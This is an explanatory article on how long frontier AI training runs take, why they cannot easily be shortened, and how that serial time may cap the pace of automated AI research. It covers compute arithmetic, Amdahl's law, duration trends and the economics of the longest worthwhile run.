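# How the duration of frontier training runs limits the pace of AI progress

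## The argument that training time limits AI progress

The most capable AI models come from training runs, long computations in which thousands of specialized chips together set the values of a model's internal numbers. The largest runs take weeks to months of wall-clock time, measured from start to finish. Hiring more researchers does not by itself shorten a run.

That wait matters for forecasts because AI systems now do part of AI research and may come to do all of it. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers a hypothetical "software intelligence explosion" (SIE), in which AI improves AI software and progress keeps accelerating without any more chips. The paper names two major obstacles: a fixed stock of computing power limits how many experiments can run at once, and each new generation of AI could take months to train. Eth and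 Davidson think both have plausible workarounds. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026), by an economist at the research institute Epoch AI, describes the second obstacle more generally. Training runs and experiments have "serial depth", meaning that some of their computations must wait for earlier ones, so more computing power allows more runs at once but does not shorten any single run.

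### What happens in a training run

A language model is a large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters. It is far from the newest model, but Meta's Llama Team described its training in unusual detail in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a body of text, which for Llama 3 was 15.6 trillion tokens long. This produces a base model, which has a great deal of knowledge but does not yet follow instructions the way an assistant would. Post-training is all the training after that. For Llama 3, it consisted of six rounds of training on example answers and on human judgments of which of two answers was better. Developers have since put much more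 emphasis on reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training adjusts it according to scores for its attempts. Meta's team had avoided the more complex RL algorithms because it found them less stable and harder to scale.

Pretraining proceeds in gradient steps. In each step, the chips run some text through the model, measure the error in its predictions, and compute the gradient, which is how much a small change to each weight would affect that error. They then adjust all the weights slightly to reduce the error. The amount of text in each step is the batch size. For Llama 3.1 405B, it began at 4 million tokens, soon doubled to 8 million, and doubled again to 16 million after 2.87 trillion tokens of training. The team scheduled 1.2 million steps.

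Training steps run one after another because a gradient is accurate only near the weights used to compute it. Step 501 starts from the weights that step 500 produces, so it cannot begin until step 500 ends.

Many chips can share the work of a single training step. A batch late in the training of Llama 3.1 405B held 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens each. Meta divided its 16,384 chips into 128 groups of 128 and gave each group 16 sequences. Within each group, the chips split up the model's layers and the matrices inside each layer. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains that the groups must combine their gradients once per step, before the weights can change.

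Developers cannot feasibly skip the sequence by testing a great many sets of weights at the same time and keeping the best. Trammell calculates that even if every parameter were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings, and light would need vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross a structure that stored them all. Gradient descent makes training feasible by replacing that search with a series of steps that the chips have to carry out in order.

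### From compute to calendar time

Researchers measure the size of a run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers. A simple identity connects the total to the calendar:

compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Peak speed is the fastest rate of arithmetic a chip can reach on paper, and utilization is the share of it that a run achieves. Chips lose the rest mainly while they wait for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the methods behind the institute's database of models, puts typical utilization for large runs at 30–50%. Epoch uses the identity to estimate compute when a developer discloses only hardware and duration. It works just as well for finding the time:

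time = compute ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilization)

For Llama 3.1 405B every term is public. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the gradient, so the total is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The chips were H100s, for which NVIDIA gives a peak of 989 trillion operations per second in the number format Meta used. Meta got about 400 trillion out of each, a utilization of roughly 40%. With 16,384 chips:

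3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ (16,384 × 4 × 10¹⁴ per second) ≈ 5.8 million seconds ≈ 67 days

Meta's model card provides an independent check. It gives 30.84 million chip-hours for training the 405B model, which comes to 78 days if all 16,384 chips worked throughout. Downtime explains some of the gap between this figure and the earlier estimate. During one 54-day stretch, the job stopped 466 times, mostly because of faulty hardware, and a single failed chip could force the whole job to restart. Automatic recovery still kept useful training above 90% of elapsed time. Utilization also dropped to 38% when the team moved on to very long sequences. It is safe to say the run took two to three months.

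The calculation doesn't show whether the run had to take that long. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that, with the batch held at 16 million tokens, each chip managed 430 trillion operations per second in a cluster of 8,192 and 400 trillion in a cluster of 16,384. Put into the identity, those figures give 125 days on the smaller cluster and 67 on the larger, so doubling the chips nearly halves the time. A developer in that range could therefore shorten a slow run by spending more on chips.

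The small loss of speed per chip is a first sign of a different kind of limit. Twice as many groups were sharing the same batch, so each had half as many sequences to process, and the Llama team attributes the drop to exactly this. If a developer keeps adding chips, each chip's share of the batch keeps shrinking, until the chips spend most of a step waiting for one another. The identity still holds at that point, but utilization now falls about as fast as the number of chips rises, and the time stops improving. A second relation takes over:

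time ≥ number of gradient steps × shortest possible time per step

Training runs have a serial limit, a minimum duration that remains however many workers or chips a developer adds, because some steps must wait for others. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about five seconds per step. If, for illustration, no step could take less than one second, 1.2 million steps would take about two weeks on even the fastest cluster. The actual minimum depends on how quickly chips can exchange data and how far larger batches can reduce the number of steps.

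The length of past runs is weak evidence about how short a run could be. According to Epoch AI, the original Transformer, the forerunner of today's language models, trained for 12 hours on 8 chips in 2017, while Llama 3.1 405B trained for about two months on about 16,000 chips. Developers used the extra chips to train much larger models, and they also let the runs get longer.

### The argument in four premises

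The case for training time as a limit on AI progress can now be set down in order:

1. Frontier training runs take months.
2. Adding chips or researchers cannot shorten them by much.
3. Each new generation of models needs such a run.
4. Research labor, even in unlimited supply, cannot remove that wait, so the rate at which generations follow one another stays bounded.

The fourth is mostly a conclusion from the others, though it does add a claim about research labor.

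Records of actual training runs provide good evidence for the first premise. In a dataset of 38 frontier language models, Epoch AI found that training time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020.

Records of what developers have done cannot establish the second premise, because they do not show what developers were unable to do. The relevant evidence includes experiments on batch size, which measure how far developers can use more chips to reduce the number of training steps, and measurements of communication delays between chips. The premise applies to a given state of technology. Trammell accepts that technical advances such as faster chips would shorten a run, and denies only that more of the same chips would.

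Whether the third premise holds depends on how developers improve their models in practice, and in particular on how much they gain by continuing to train an existing base model or by giving it better tools. If those gains are large, a bound on the number of generations per year is only a loose bound on progress. The bound is also loose because the argument doesn't limit how much better each generation is than the last. A developer that produced only three generations a year could still advance very fast if each were a big enough improvement.

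Nobody has observed unlimited research labor, so the evidence on the fourth premise comes from economic models and analogy. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, implement them and test them, probably several times over. Trammell suggests gathering some experimental evidence by giving larger and larger populations of AI agents the same research problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed period.

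### Amdahl's law

In *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, Amdahl (1967), then a computer designer at IBM, used the arithmetic behind the fourth premise to argue against placing too much hope in machines with many processors. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed in production managed data, and that work appeared to be sequential. Amdahl thought special-purpose designs might halve this share but were very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. The overhead alone would then limit a machine to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one, no matter how many processors handled the rest.

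The paper contains no equations. The formula that now carries Amdahl's name is

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original time that can go faster and s is how many times faster it goes. As s grows without limit, p/s vanishes and the speedup approaches 1 ÷ (1 − p). The part that stays slow sets the ceiling.

A developer might need 12 months per generation, including a 3-month training run that nothing can shorten. The other 9 months are research, engineering and testing, so p is 0.75. If AI makes that work 10 times faster, the cycle drops to 3.9 months, a speedup of about 3.1. At 100 times faster, the cycle is still 3.09 months. With unlimited speed it is 3 months, a maximum speedup of 4. These figures are roughly realistic. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by the research organization Forethought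 in March 2025, put a leading training run at about 3 months and the gap between frontier releases at one to two years. With a two-year gap and the same training run, the maximum speedup would be 8.

Amdahl's law is often invoked in debates about automated research. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* applies it to a well-known scenario of very rapid AI progress. One reply is that AI researchers would think faster as well as being more numerous, so even tasks that can't be divided would take less time. This seems right for tasks limited by the speed of thought, but faster thinking does little to shorten a training run already under way, because its pace depends on the chips.

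The ceiling of 4 rests on two unstated assumptions. The formula adds 9 months of research to 3 months of training as though the stages never overlapped. Forethought makes the same assumption in its basic model but calls it a simplification, since developers keep improving their software while the next model trains. If the stages overlapped completely, a new generation would already arrive every 9 months, the length of the longer stage. Infinitely fast research would cut that to 3 months, a threefold gain instead of a fourfold one. A developer with enough chips could also stagger several runs, starting a new one each month. Models would then appear monthly, although each would still take 3 months to train and would use only a portion of the chips. But a model that finished in March could not help design a run that began in February. Under heavy overlap, then, serial training time limits how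 quickly one generation can contribute to the next, which is what matters if AI is to speed up its own development, rather than how often models come out.

The other hidden assumption is that the length of a training run is fixed at 3 months. When researchers find a training method that needs half the compute for the same result, they can train a more capable model in the usual time or an equally capable one in half the time. The second option would cut the run to six weeks and raise the ceiling from 4 to 8 runs a year, but the developer would give up the gain in capability. Forethought relies on this trade-off to argue that retraining would slow an SIE without blocking it, provided that training parallelizes well enough. If it does not, Forethought says, retraining could slow the SIE much more.

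## How long frontier training runs last

As far as outsiders can tell, the largest language models from 2023 to early 2025 each took about three months to train. A few years earlier, training took weeks. Epoch AI puts the training time of OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) at 15 days, Google's PaLM (2022) at 64 days, and OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) at 95 days.

### The trend

Epoch AI found that training runs for frontier language models grew longer by a factor of 1.4 a year, a rate that would double their length about every two years. It used 38 models, each among the five largest by training compute when it came out, though some of their training times are estimates. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training time against publication date, which assumes that durations grow by the same factor every year. Refitting the line to random resamples of the 38 models gave a 90% interval of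 1.3 to 1.5 for the yearly growth factor.

Training runs lengthened more slowly outside the frontier. Epoch AI finds that training time grew by a factor of 1.2 a year across notable AI models since 2010, excluding those that fine-tune an existing model. That set includes systems for vision, biology and games, and many of the recent ones still train in days. It also includes some very long runs that used little compute by today's standards. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, trained for 296 days in 2019, longer than any language model in the dataset.

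*Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, an earlier analysis by students working with the institute in 2023, covered 95 runs of all sizes and found no trend in average length over time. Only each year's longest run tended to get longer. So the lengthening seems to have come mainly from frontier developers, who were trying to fit as much compute as they could into a single model.

### How much longer runs contributed

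Compute is the product of chips, speed, utilization and time, so growth in compute can be divided among them. For the largest models since 2018, Epoch AI estimates that the speed of each chip grew 1.41 times a year, the number of chips 1.69 times, and training time 1.53 times. Because the factors multiply, their shares have to be compared by logarithms:

ln 1.53 ÷ (ln 1.41 + ln 1.69 + ln 1.53) ≈ 0.43 ÷ 1.29 ≈ 0.33

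Longer runs therefore accounted for about a third of the growth, more chips for about 41%, and faster chips for about 27%. Utilization may have added a little, but the institute had estimates of it for only 22 models and left it out.

The one-third figure depends on the period chosen. It is based on training time growing 1.53 times a year, with a range of 1.37 to 1.71 between the 10th and 90th percentiles. In the set of 38 models, training time grew 1.4 times a year, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* currently estimates that compute grows 5 times a year. At those rates, longer runs would have supplied only about a fifth of the growth in compute.

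Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that compute for frontier models grew 4.8-fold a year from 2020, and estimates that it would have grown 3.2-fold a year if every run had lasted exactly one year. The second figure is much less certain, with a 90% interval of 2.3 to 4.3, because only 19 of 42 frontier models had estimates of both compute and duration.

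### What developers have disclosed

For closed models such as GPT-4, these datasets rely on outside estimates. Developers' own reports are more reliable, but most developers who publish them train smaller models.

The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours on 2,048 chips, which works out to about 54 days. Its stated rate of 3.7 days per trillion tokens gives a similar figure, about 55 days for 14.8 trillion tokens.

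Three later reports describe open models. *Apertus* (2025) covers a 70-billion-parameter model from a Swiss supercomputing center. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full calendar for a 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit. *EngGPT2* (2026) covers a much smaller run.

| Model | Report | Chips | Compute (FLOP) | Duration | Source |
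|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | – | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 days | Epoch AI |
| PaLM | Apr 2022 | – | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 64 days | Epoch AI |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Jul 2024 | 16,384 H100 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 78 days (from chip-hours) | Meta |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 2,048 H800 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ * | 54 days pretraining (from chip-hours) | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| Apertus 70B | Sep 2025 | 4,096 Grace-Hopper | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | about 90 days pretraining (developers' estimate) | *Apertus* |
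| Olmo 3 Think 32B | Dec 2025 | 512, then 1,024 H100 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ * | 47 days pretraining, 9 days post-training | Ettinger and colleagues |
| EngGPT2 | Mar 2026 | up to 512 A100 | 5.5 × 10²² * | 23 days pretraining, about 18 days for later stages | *EngGPT2* |

Starred figures are calculations, from parameters and tokens for DeepSeek-V3 and Olmo 3, and from chip-hours and utilization for EngGPT2. They cover pretraining only.

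Among the five runs since 2024, compute varies by a factor of nearly 700, but pretraining time varies by a factor of only about 4. Developers with more compute have mostly used more chips rather than trained for much longer. For example, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 405B needed 11 times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek-V3 for comparable or worse performance. But DeepSeek-V3 was trained on an eighth as many chips, so its run was only about a quarter shorter.

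A small cluster can also make a modest model slow to train. Falcon-180B, which the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released in 2023, used a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, yet Epoch AI lists its training time as 180 days. Its cluster had 4,096 chips, a quarter as many as Meta used for Llama. The length of such a run depends on the hardware a developer could get or was willing to pay for, so it is poor evidence of a serial limit.

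### What counts as the duration

Published durations don't all measure the same thing. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on predicting pretraining performance, defines the full duration of a run as the time spent on useful training plus the time spent starting up, recovering from faults and saving checkpoints (stored copies of the model's state from which a run can resume). The definition excludes time spent waiting for a cluster to become free.

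Dividing chip-hours by chips can underestimate how long a run lasted. The main run of Apertus 70B used about 6 million chip-hours, or 61 days on 4,096 chips. But *Apertus* notes that this total excludes failures, downtime and early performance problems. The 90 days in the table are the developers' estimate for a realistic run with overheads, once a production setup is working. The actual calendar time, including the time spent getting the setup working, may have been longer.

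Even for Llama 3.1 405B, Epoch AI lists a training time of 89 days, compared with the 67 and 78 days calculated earlier. Differences this large barely affect the claim that frontier runs take months, but they make it hard to detect a 10 or 20% change in duration from one model to the next.

Olmo 3's main pretraining phase ran fairly smoothly but still lost roughly a fifth of its potential output to crashes and other slowdowns. Ettinger and colleagues report that it took 9.5 days on 512 chips and then 35 days on 1,024, including all restarts after crashes. At the normal speed they report, 1,960 tokens per second per chip, the same chips would have processed about 6.9 trillion tokens in that time. The run covered 5.5 trillion.

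In the same run, the developer shortened training by adding chips partway through. If the team had stayed on 512 chips at the same pace, the main phase would have taken about 80 days instead of 44.5. Epoch AI thinks frontier developers can also add chips mid-run, with some engineering effort. Software can also improve during a run. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a mid-run upgrade that made training on 2,048 chips about 5% faster.

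Including post-training lengthens a run by more than its share of compute would suggest. DeepSeek's post-training used 5,000 chip-hours, under 0.2% of the total. That would have taken less than three hours on its whole cluster, but it probably ran on fewer chips and took much longer. In the EngGPT2 run, mid-training (further training on a more specialized mix of data) and post-training together used about 6% of the chip-hours but took about 17 of the 41 days, because they ran on at most 64 chips, while pretraining ran on as many as 512.

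For Olmo 3, post-training added nine days. Ettinger and colleagues repeated stages with different settings, partly because the theory of RL gives less guidance on which settings will work. In one stage, they trained four versions in parallel for 36 hours, then spent about 12 hours evaluating and combining the results. The final RL runs took about five days, including at least one lost to instability. After the first release, the team continued its best RL run for another 21 days on 224 chips and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. For nearly the same model, a figure of 47, 56 or 77 days would be defensible, depending on whether it includes post-training and the extra RL. As RL takes up more of frontier training, pretraining time alone becomes a less complete measure of how long a new model takes.

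### Hardware failures in larger clusters

Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B stopped about once every three hours. Only three of the stoppages needed significant manual work, and software handled the rest.

Larger clusters fail more often and take longer to restart. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, reports that a job on about 32,000 chips spent 95–97% of its time on useful training. At 100,000 chips, Meta's engineers expected a failure every 18 minutes. Recovery took up to 10 minutes, partly because reconnecting the chips took about 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds in a cluster of 16,000. A 10-minute recovery would leave 8 minutes of useful training out of every 18, or 44%.

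At that rate, tripling the cluster would have made training only 1.4 times faster, even before counting other losses. A cluster of 100,000 chips at 44% does the work of 44,000 chips that never fail, while 32,000 chips at 96% do the work of about 31,000.

Salpekar and colleagues recovered most of the loss with a system that divides the cluster into groups of thousands of chips, each group with its own copy of the model. When a chip breaks, only its group stops, and the others keep training on their share of the data. The repaired group then copies the current weights from a healthy one and rejoins. In a test on 98,000 chips, the delay from each failure fell from 10 minutes to 3, and useful training time rose to 80%. The tripled cluster would then be 2.6 times faster. The method changes how much data goes into each step, which could harm the model. The team found no significant loss of quality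 in experiments on 256 chips, but those were far smaller than the runs the method is meant for.

Engineers have also saved time by detecting faults faster. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a system that inspects machines during training and detects a crashed network card within 30 seconds, instead of after the default timeout of about 10 minutes. New hardware can temporarily make faults more frequent. Arcee trained Trinity Large on newly installed chips of a new type and, as it expected, had frequent faults, which firmware updates gradually reduced.

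Epoch AI regards chip failures as an engineering problem that sets no fundamental limit on the size of a run. Meta's results support this, at least up to 100,000 chips. But failures help explain why a developer that doubles its cluster may not halve its training time in the first months of using the larger cluster.

### Whether runs were still getting longer in 2026

If Epoch's fitted trend continues, training runs would last about nine months in 2027, and Epoch thinks runs longer than that aren't worthwhile. The trend grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, so the 2027 figure implies runs of roughly four months in early 2025 and seven months in late 2026.

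The largest models had fallen below that line by early 2025. Six language models in the table of durations from Epoch AI used more than 10²⁵ FLOP:

| Model | Released | Compute (FLOP) | Training time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Dec 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 |
| Mistral Large | Feb 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 104 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Jun 2024 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 92 |
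| Llama 3.1 405B | Jul 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 |
| Grok 3 | Feb 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 |

Training time stayed near three months between GPT-4 and Grok 3, while compute grew 17-fold. Most of the lengthening since 2020 therefore seems to have happened before GPT-4, as training time rose more than sixfold in the under three years from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Six models are a small sample, and several of the durations are estimates that may be biased toward round figures such as three months. But growth of 1.4 times a year would have nearly doubled training time between GPT-4 and Grok 3, and errors of 10 or 20% are too small to hide such an increase.

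Between GPT-4 and Grok 3, training compute grew more than fourfold a year even though training runs did not get longer. Much of this growth came from xAI's unusually large cluster, so it may not be typical, but it shows that a developer can increase compute by adding hardware instead of training for longer, at least for a time.

There is little evidence for 2026. The table ends in July 2025 and has no model from Anthropic, none from OpenAI after GPT-4, and none from Google's Gemini series after the first version. Secrecy about durations was already a problem in 2023. The students who worked with the institute that year started with 746 training runs and had to drop all but 95, mostly because nobody had recorded how long they took. When the students emailed researchers about their practices, many did not reply, and many who did said they could not share the information.

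For one of Meta's larger jobs, Salpekar and colleagues list 678 interruptions on about 32,000 chips, at an average of 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, the job would have taken about 74 days if each server held eight chips, as in the cluster for Llama 3.1. This rough estimate is weak evidence because the total may combine more than one run, but it is similar to the run lengths of the earlier frontier models.

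Far larger clusters have made short runs possible. The biggest known AI data center in November 2026 had the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. At 40% utilization, it could perform about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Epoch AI lists the training of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If a single run could use the whole site efficiently, which is doubtful, the site could repeat Grok 4's training in under 10 days and Llama 3.1 405B's in less than one day.

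Developers have little reason to use such a site to repeat an old run. If the compute used in the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, a run in November 2026 would need about 4.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which the same site could finish in about 80 days. The largest clusters have therefore grown fast enough to keep up with the trend in compute without runs much longer than three months. Any claim that the leading laboratories actually trained for that long in 2026 would be a guess. The available durations don't show the upward trend resuming after 2023, but they are too sparse to rule it out.

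## Why developers do not train for longer

A developer could get more compute out of the same chips by training for a year or two instead of three months. But chips and training methods improve in the meantime, so a competitor who starts later can finish on the same day with a better model. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) uses this trade-off to estimate the longest run worth attempting. This differs from a serial limit, which is a lower limit on a run's duration.

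### The model

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget for chips and a fixed deadline. It buys all the chips on the day the run starts and uses them until the deadline. The compute a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g, the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. If it doubles every year, g is ln 2, or about 0.69.

A run of length L has to begin L years before the deadline, when chips are worse by a factor of exp(−gL). The total compute is therefore proportional to

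L × exp(−gL)

The derivative with respect to L is exp(−gL) × (1 − gL). It is positive for short runs and negative for long ones, so compute is greatest where it equals zero:

L = 1/g

Asking whether to start one day earlier gives the same answer. For a 100-day run, an extra day adds 1% to the training time, which is worthwhile if chips are improving by less than 1% a day. At the best length, the gain from an extra day equals the loss from using older chips, and the available technology improves by a factor of e, about 2.7, during the run.

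Better algorithms have the same effect as better chips if the developer settles on its algorithms when the run starts. A method that needs half the compute for the same result is worth as much as a chip that does twice the work per dollar. The two rates of improvement add, because multiplying growth factors means adding their logarithms.

A developer that wants a given capability as early as possible faces the same upper limit on the length of a run as one that wants the best model by a certain date. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) works out when to buy a computer in order to finish a calculation of fixed size soonest, if computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months. A calculation that would take more than 26 months on today's machine finishes sooner if the researcher waits. After the ideal wait, it always takes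 26 months to run, which is 18 ÷ ln 2, or 1/g again. The best wait for a 41-month calculation, for instance, is about a year, and it then finishes about three months earlier than if it had started immediately.

### Estimates of the limit

The answer depends heavily on which improvements a developer gains by waiting. The first four rows below are based on the growth rates Sevilla and colleagues used in 2022, and the last on Epoch AI's revised rates from 2025.

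| What improves while the developer waits | Combined growth per year | g | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.3× | 0.28 | 3.55 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 2.3× | 0.82 | 1.22 years |
| Hardware and budgets | 3.7× | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budgets | 6.4× | 1.85 | 6.5 months |
| Hardware and algorithms, 2025 rates | 4.1× | 1.40 | 8.6 months |

Hardware progress alone would limit training runs to about three and a half years, far longer than any frontier language model has trained. But budgets for the largest runs were growing much faster than hardware was improving, at about 2.8-fold a year, so a developer that waited would have more money as well as better chips. Accounting for both lowers the limit to about nine months.

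The 2022 figure for algorithms was the weakest input. It came from a finding in computer vision that the compute needed for a fixed result had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI now estimates that algorithms improve 3-fold a year, with an interval of 2 to 6, and that hardware price-performance improves 1.35-fold. Together they give

1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 1 ÷ 1.40 ≈ 0.715 years ≈ 8.6 months

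with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because of the uncertainty about algorithms.

Epoch AI leaves growing budgets out of the revised estimate because developers who can add chips mid-run need not delay the start until they have more money. They still have a reason to wait for better hardware, because money spent on today's chips can't be spent on next year's. When Sevilla and colleagues considered only hardware and budgets, letting developers add chips mid-run removed budget growth from the formula and returned the limit to 3.55 years.

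Budget growth still affects the limit on run length when algorithms are improving too. An analysis added to *The longest training run* in May 2026 assumes that developers can add chips during a run but must keep the algorithms they started with. With the 2022 rates, the limit is 10.2 months, compared with 14.6 months if budgets don't grow. Rising budgets shorten it because much of a long run's compute arrives late and is used with aging algorithms. With the 2025 rates for hardware and algorithms, and budgets still growing 2.8-fold a year, the same equation gives about 6.6 months. The 8.6-month figure may therefore be somewhat too high even on its own assumptions about technology.

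The limit is also soft. At 2025 rates, a six-month run and a twelve-month run each provide about 94% as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) as the ideal 8.6-month run. A three-month run provides 67%, and a two-year run 46%. Stopping a few months early sacrifices little effective compute compared with the several-fold yearly growth in training compute, so even a small advantage from releasing earlier or freeing up chips could justify a much shorter run.

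### When runs might reach it

Epoch AI estimated that the length of frontier runs was growing by a factor of 1.4 a year, and forecast that it would reach the limit around May 2027. It also repeatedly sampled a trend and a limit from their uncertainty distributions and calculated when they would cross. The middle 90% of the dates fell between August 2025 and September 2029.

The forecast depends on runs continuing to get longer, but the largest known models from 2023 to early 2025 all trained for about three months. If runs still took three months at the end of 2026 and then lengthened by a factor of 1.4 each year, they would not reach 8.6 months until early 2030. The forecast date of May 2027 therefore looks too early, although it is hard to rule out without recent disclosures.

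### The model compared with past runs

*Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, by the students who worked with the institute in 2023, is the most detailed criticism. It argues that two of the model's assumptions are false in ways that matter.

The estimate assumes that hardware improves smoothly, but new chips appear every one to two years, and most runs are shorter than that. A developer that delays a three-month run by a month will usually find the same chips on sale. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* reports an average gain of 49% a year since 2023, but the gain was only 6% a year until mid-2024, after which performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Hardware progress alone would put the limit at 17 years in the first period and 17 months in the second. If algorithms also improve 3-fold a year, the limits become 10.4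 and 6.7 months. Uneven hardware progress therefore has only a limited effect on the estimate, because most of g now comes from algorithms. Sudden jumps in algorithms would be a bigger problem.

The other assumption is that a developer buys its chips for one run. But it can use them for the next run or rent them out, so buying chips shortly before a deadline wastes much less money than it does in the model. If developers could rent any number of chips for any length of time, the best strategy under the model would be to wait until the last moment and then train on an enormous cluster. Sevilla and colleagues had noticed this too, and said that their model should not apply to developers who rent a small fraction of the available capacity. The strategy would not work for a large run because no supplier has that many chips to spare and, as the students pointed out, there is a limit to how far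 training can be parallelized.

The limit on run length also applies to a developer that already owns its cluster. Waiting won't improve its hardware, but it can still get better algorithms. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, the formula gives a limit of 1 ÷ ln 3 years, or about 11 months. The cluster can also do other useful work before the run starts, which favors an even shorter run.

The students then checked the model against records of 95 past runs. The longest had lasted six months, which exceeded the strictest version of the limit (5.4 months with the rates they used) but none of the others.

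The model was much worse at explaining how developers choose. On average, runs used chips released 2.5 years earlier, which gave developers roughly half the compute per dollar of the best hardware available. If developers had been trading run length against hardware quality, longer runs should have used worse chips than shorter runs in the same year. The students found this pattern only in 2016, for which they had four runs. They also found that longer runs got far more compute per dollar, and inferred that most developers could have gained by training for longer.

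That last result is weaker than it looks. Compute per dollar is partly calculated from the length of the run, as the students acknowledged, so the two would be correlated however developers behaved. The correlation is also consistent with an upper limit on run length, since the formula implies that lengthening a run increases compute per dollar until the run reaches 1/g. The pattern was the same among larger runs, but "larger" meant above 10²⁰ FLOP, about a three-thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3. The test is good evidence about ordinary machine learning research up to 2023, but much weaker evidence about the few companies that train frontier models.

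The students also asked members of EleutherAI, an open research group, how developers decide how long to train. The members replied that hardware and software progress were too hard to predict for anyone to plan around them in the way the model assumes. The students were more than 95% confident that the model did not describe past decisions, and 85% confident that it would remain significantly inaccurate. They still thought the model's limits on training time were plausible. Their own rough estimate from the data was about six months for runs before 2030, which is lower than most of those limits.

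Replying in the comments on *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, Epoch largely accepts this division. It suggests that in practice developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing later. But Epoch still expects a limit of about a year to hold roughly, as long as hardware and algorithms keep improving at their recent pace.

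Both positions can be correct. The claim that no run will last much longer than 1/g is about which runs can compete, so it can hold even if no developer calculates 1/g. A developer that trains for too long, for whatever reason, will find that others have released better models. The claim that developers choose runs of length 1/g is much stronger, and the evidence is against it. Most of the considerations the model leaves out, such as the benefits of an early release and uncertainty about future technology, favor runs shorter than 1/g. They would keep runs under the limit without bringing them close to it.

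Meta stopped training a smaller version of Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters, partly because it wanted the chips for testing ideas for Llama 4. In *Mark Zuckerberg* (2024), an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Meta's chief executive said that the model was still improving after about 15 trillion tokens and would probably have got somewhat better with more. Meta was comparing another month of training with other uses of the same chips, and the formula leaves out that comparison.

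Some runs do last longer, such as OpenAI Five's, which took nearly ten months. But OpenAI kept changing the system's design during the run, so it was not committed to the methods it had started with. When the company later trained a new agent from scratch with the final design, that agent needed only about a fifth of the training. This example illustrates the model's argument that a long run can be viable if the developer can upgrade it along the way, but that starting again with better methods can still require far less training.

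### Faster progress means shorter runs

Because the limit is 1/g, it falls when progress speeds up. If algorithms improved 10-fold a year, the limit from algorithms alone would be

1 ÷ ln 10 ≈ 0.43 years ≈ 5.2 months

and with hardware also improving by 49% a year, it would be about 4.4 months. That pace may already be here. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives 10-fold a year as its best guess for software progress, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The corresponding limits, again including hardware, run from 11 months down to 2.8. At the fast end, the three-month runs of recent years would already be as long as is worthwhile.

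But the 10-fold estimate probably overstates how much a developer gains by waiting. It covers all training, including post-training, and much of the improvement may come from better data. A developer can often adopt new data partway through a run and new post-training methods after pretraining ends, so it can benefit from them without delaying the start. Some measured progress may also come from scale rather than new discoveries. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, the Transformer's advantage over an older design rose from 6.3-fold to 26-fold as training compute increased 30-fold. A developer gets that kind of gain by using more compute, no matter when it starts the run. The best length for a run depends on how fast the parts of the method that must stay fixed during the run are improving, and nobody has measured that rate separately.

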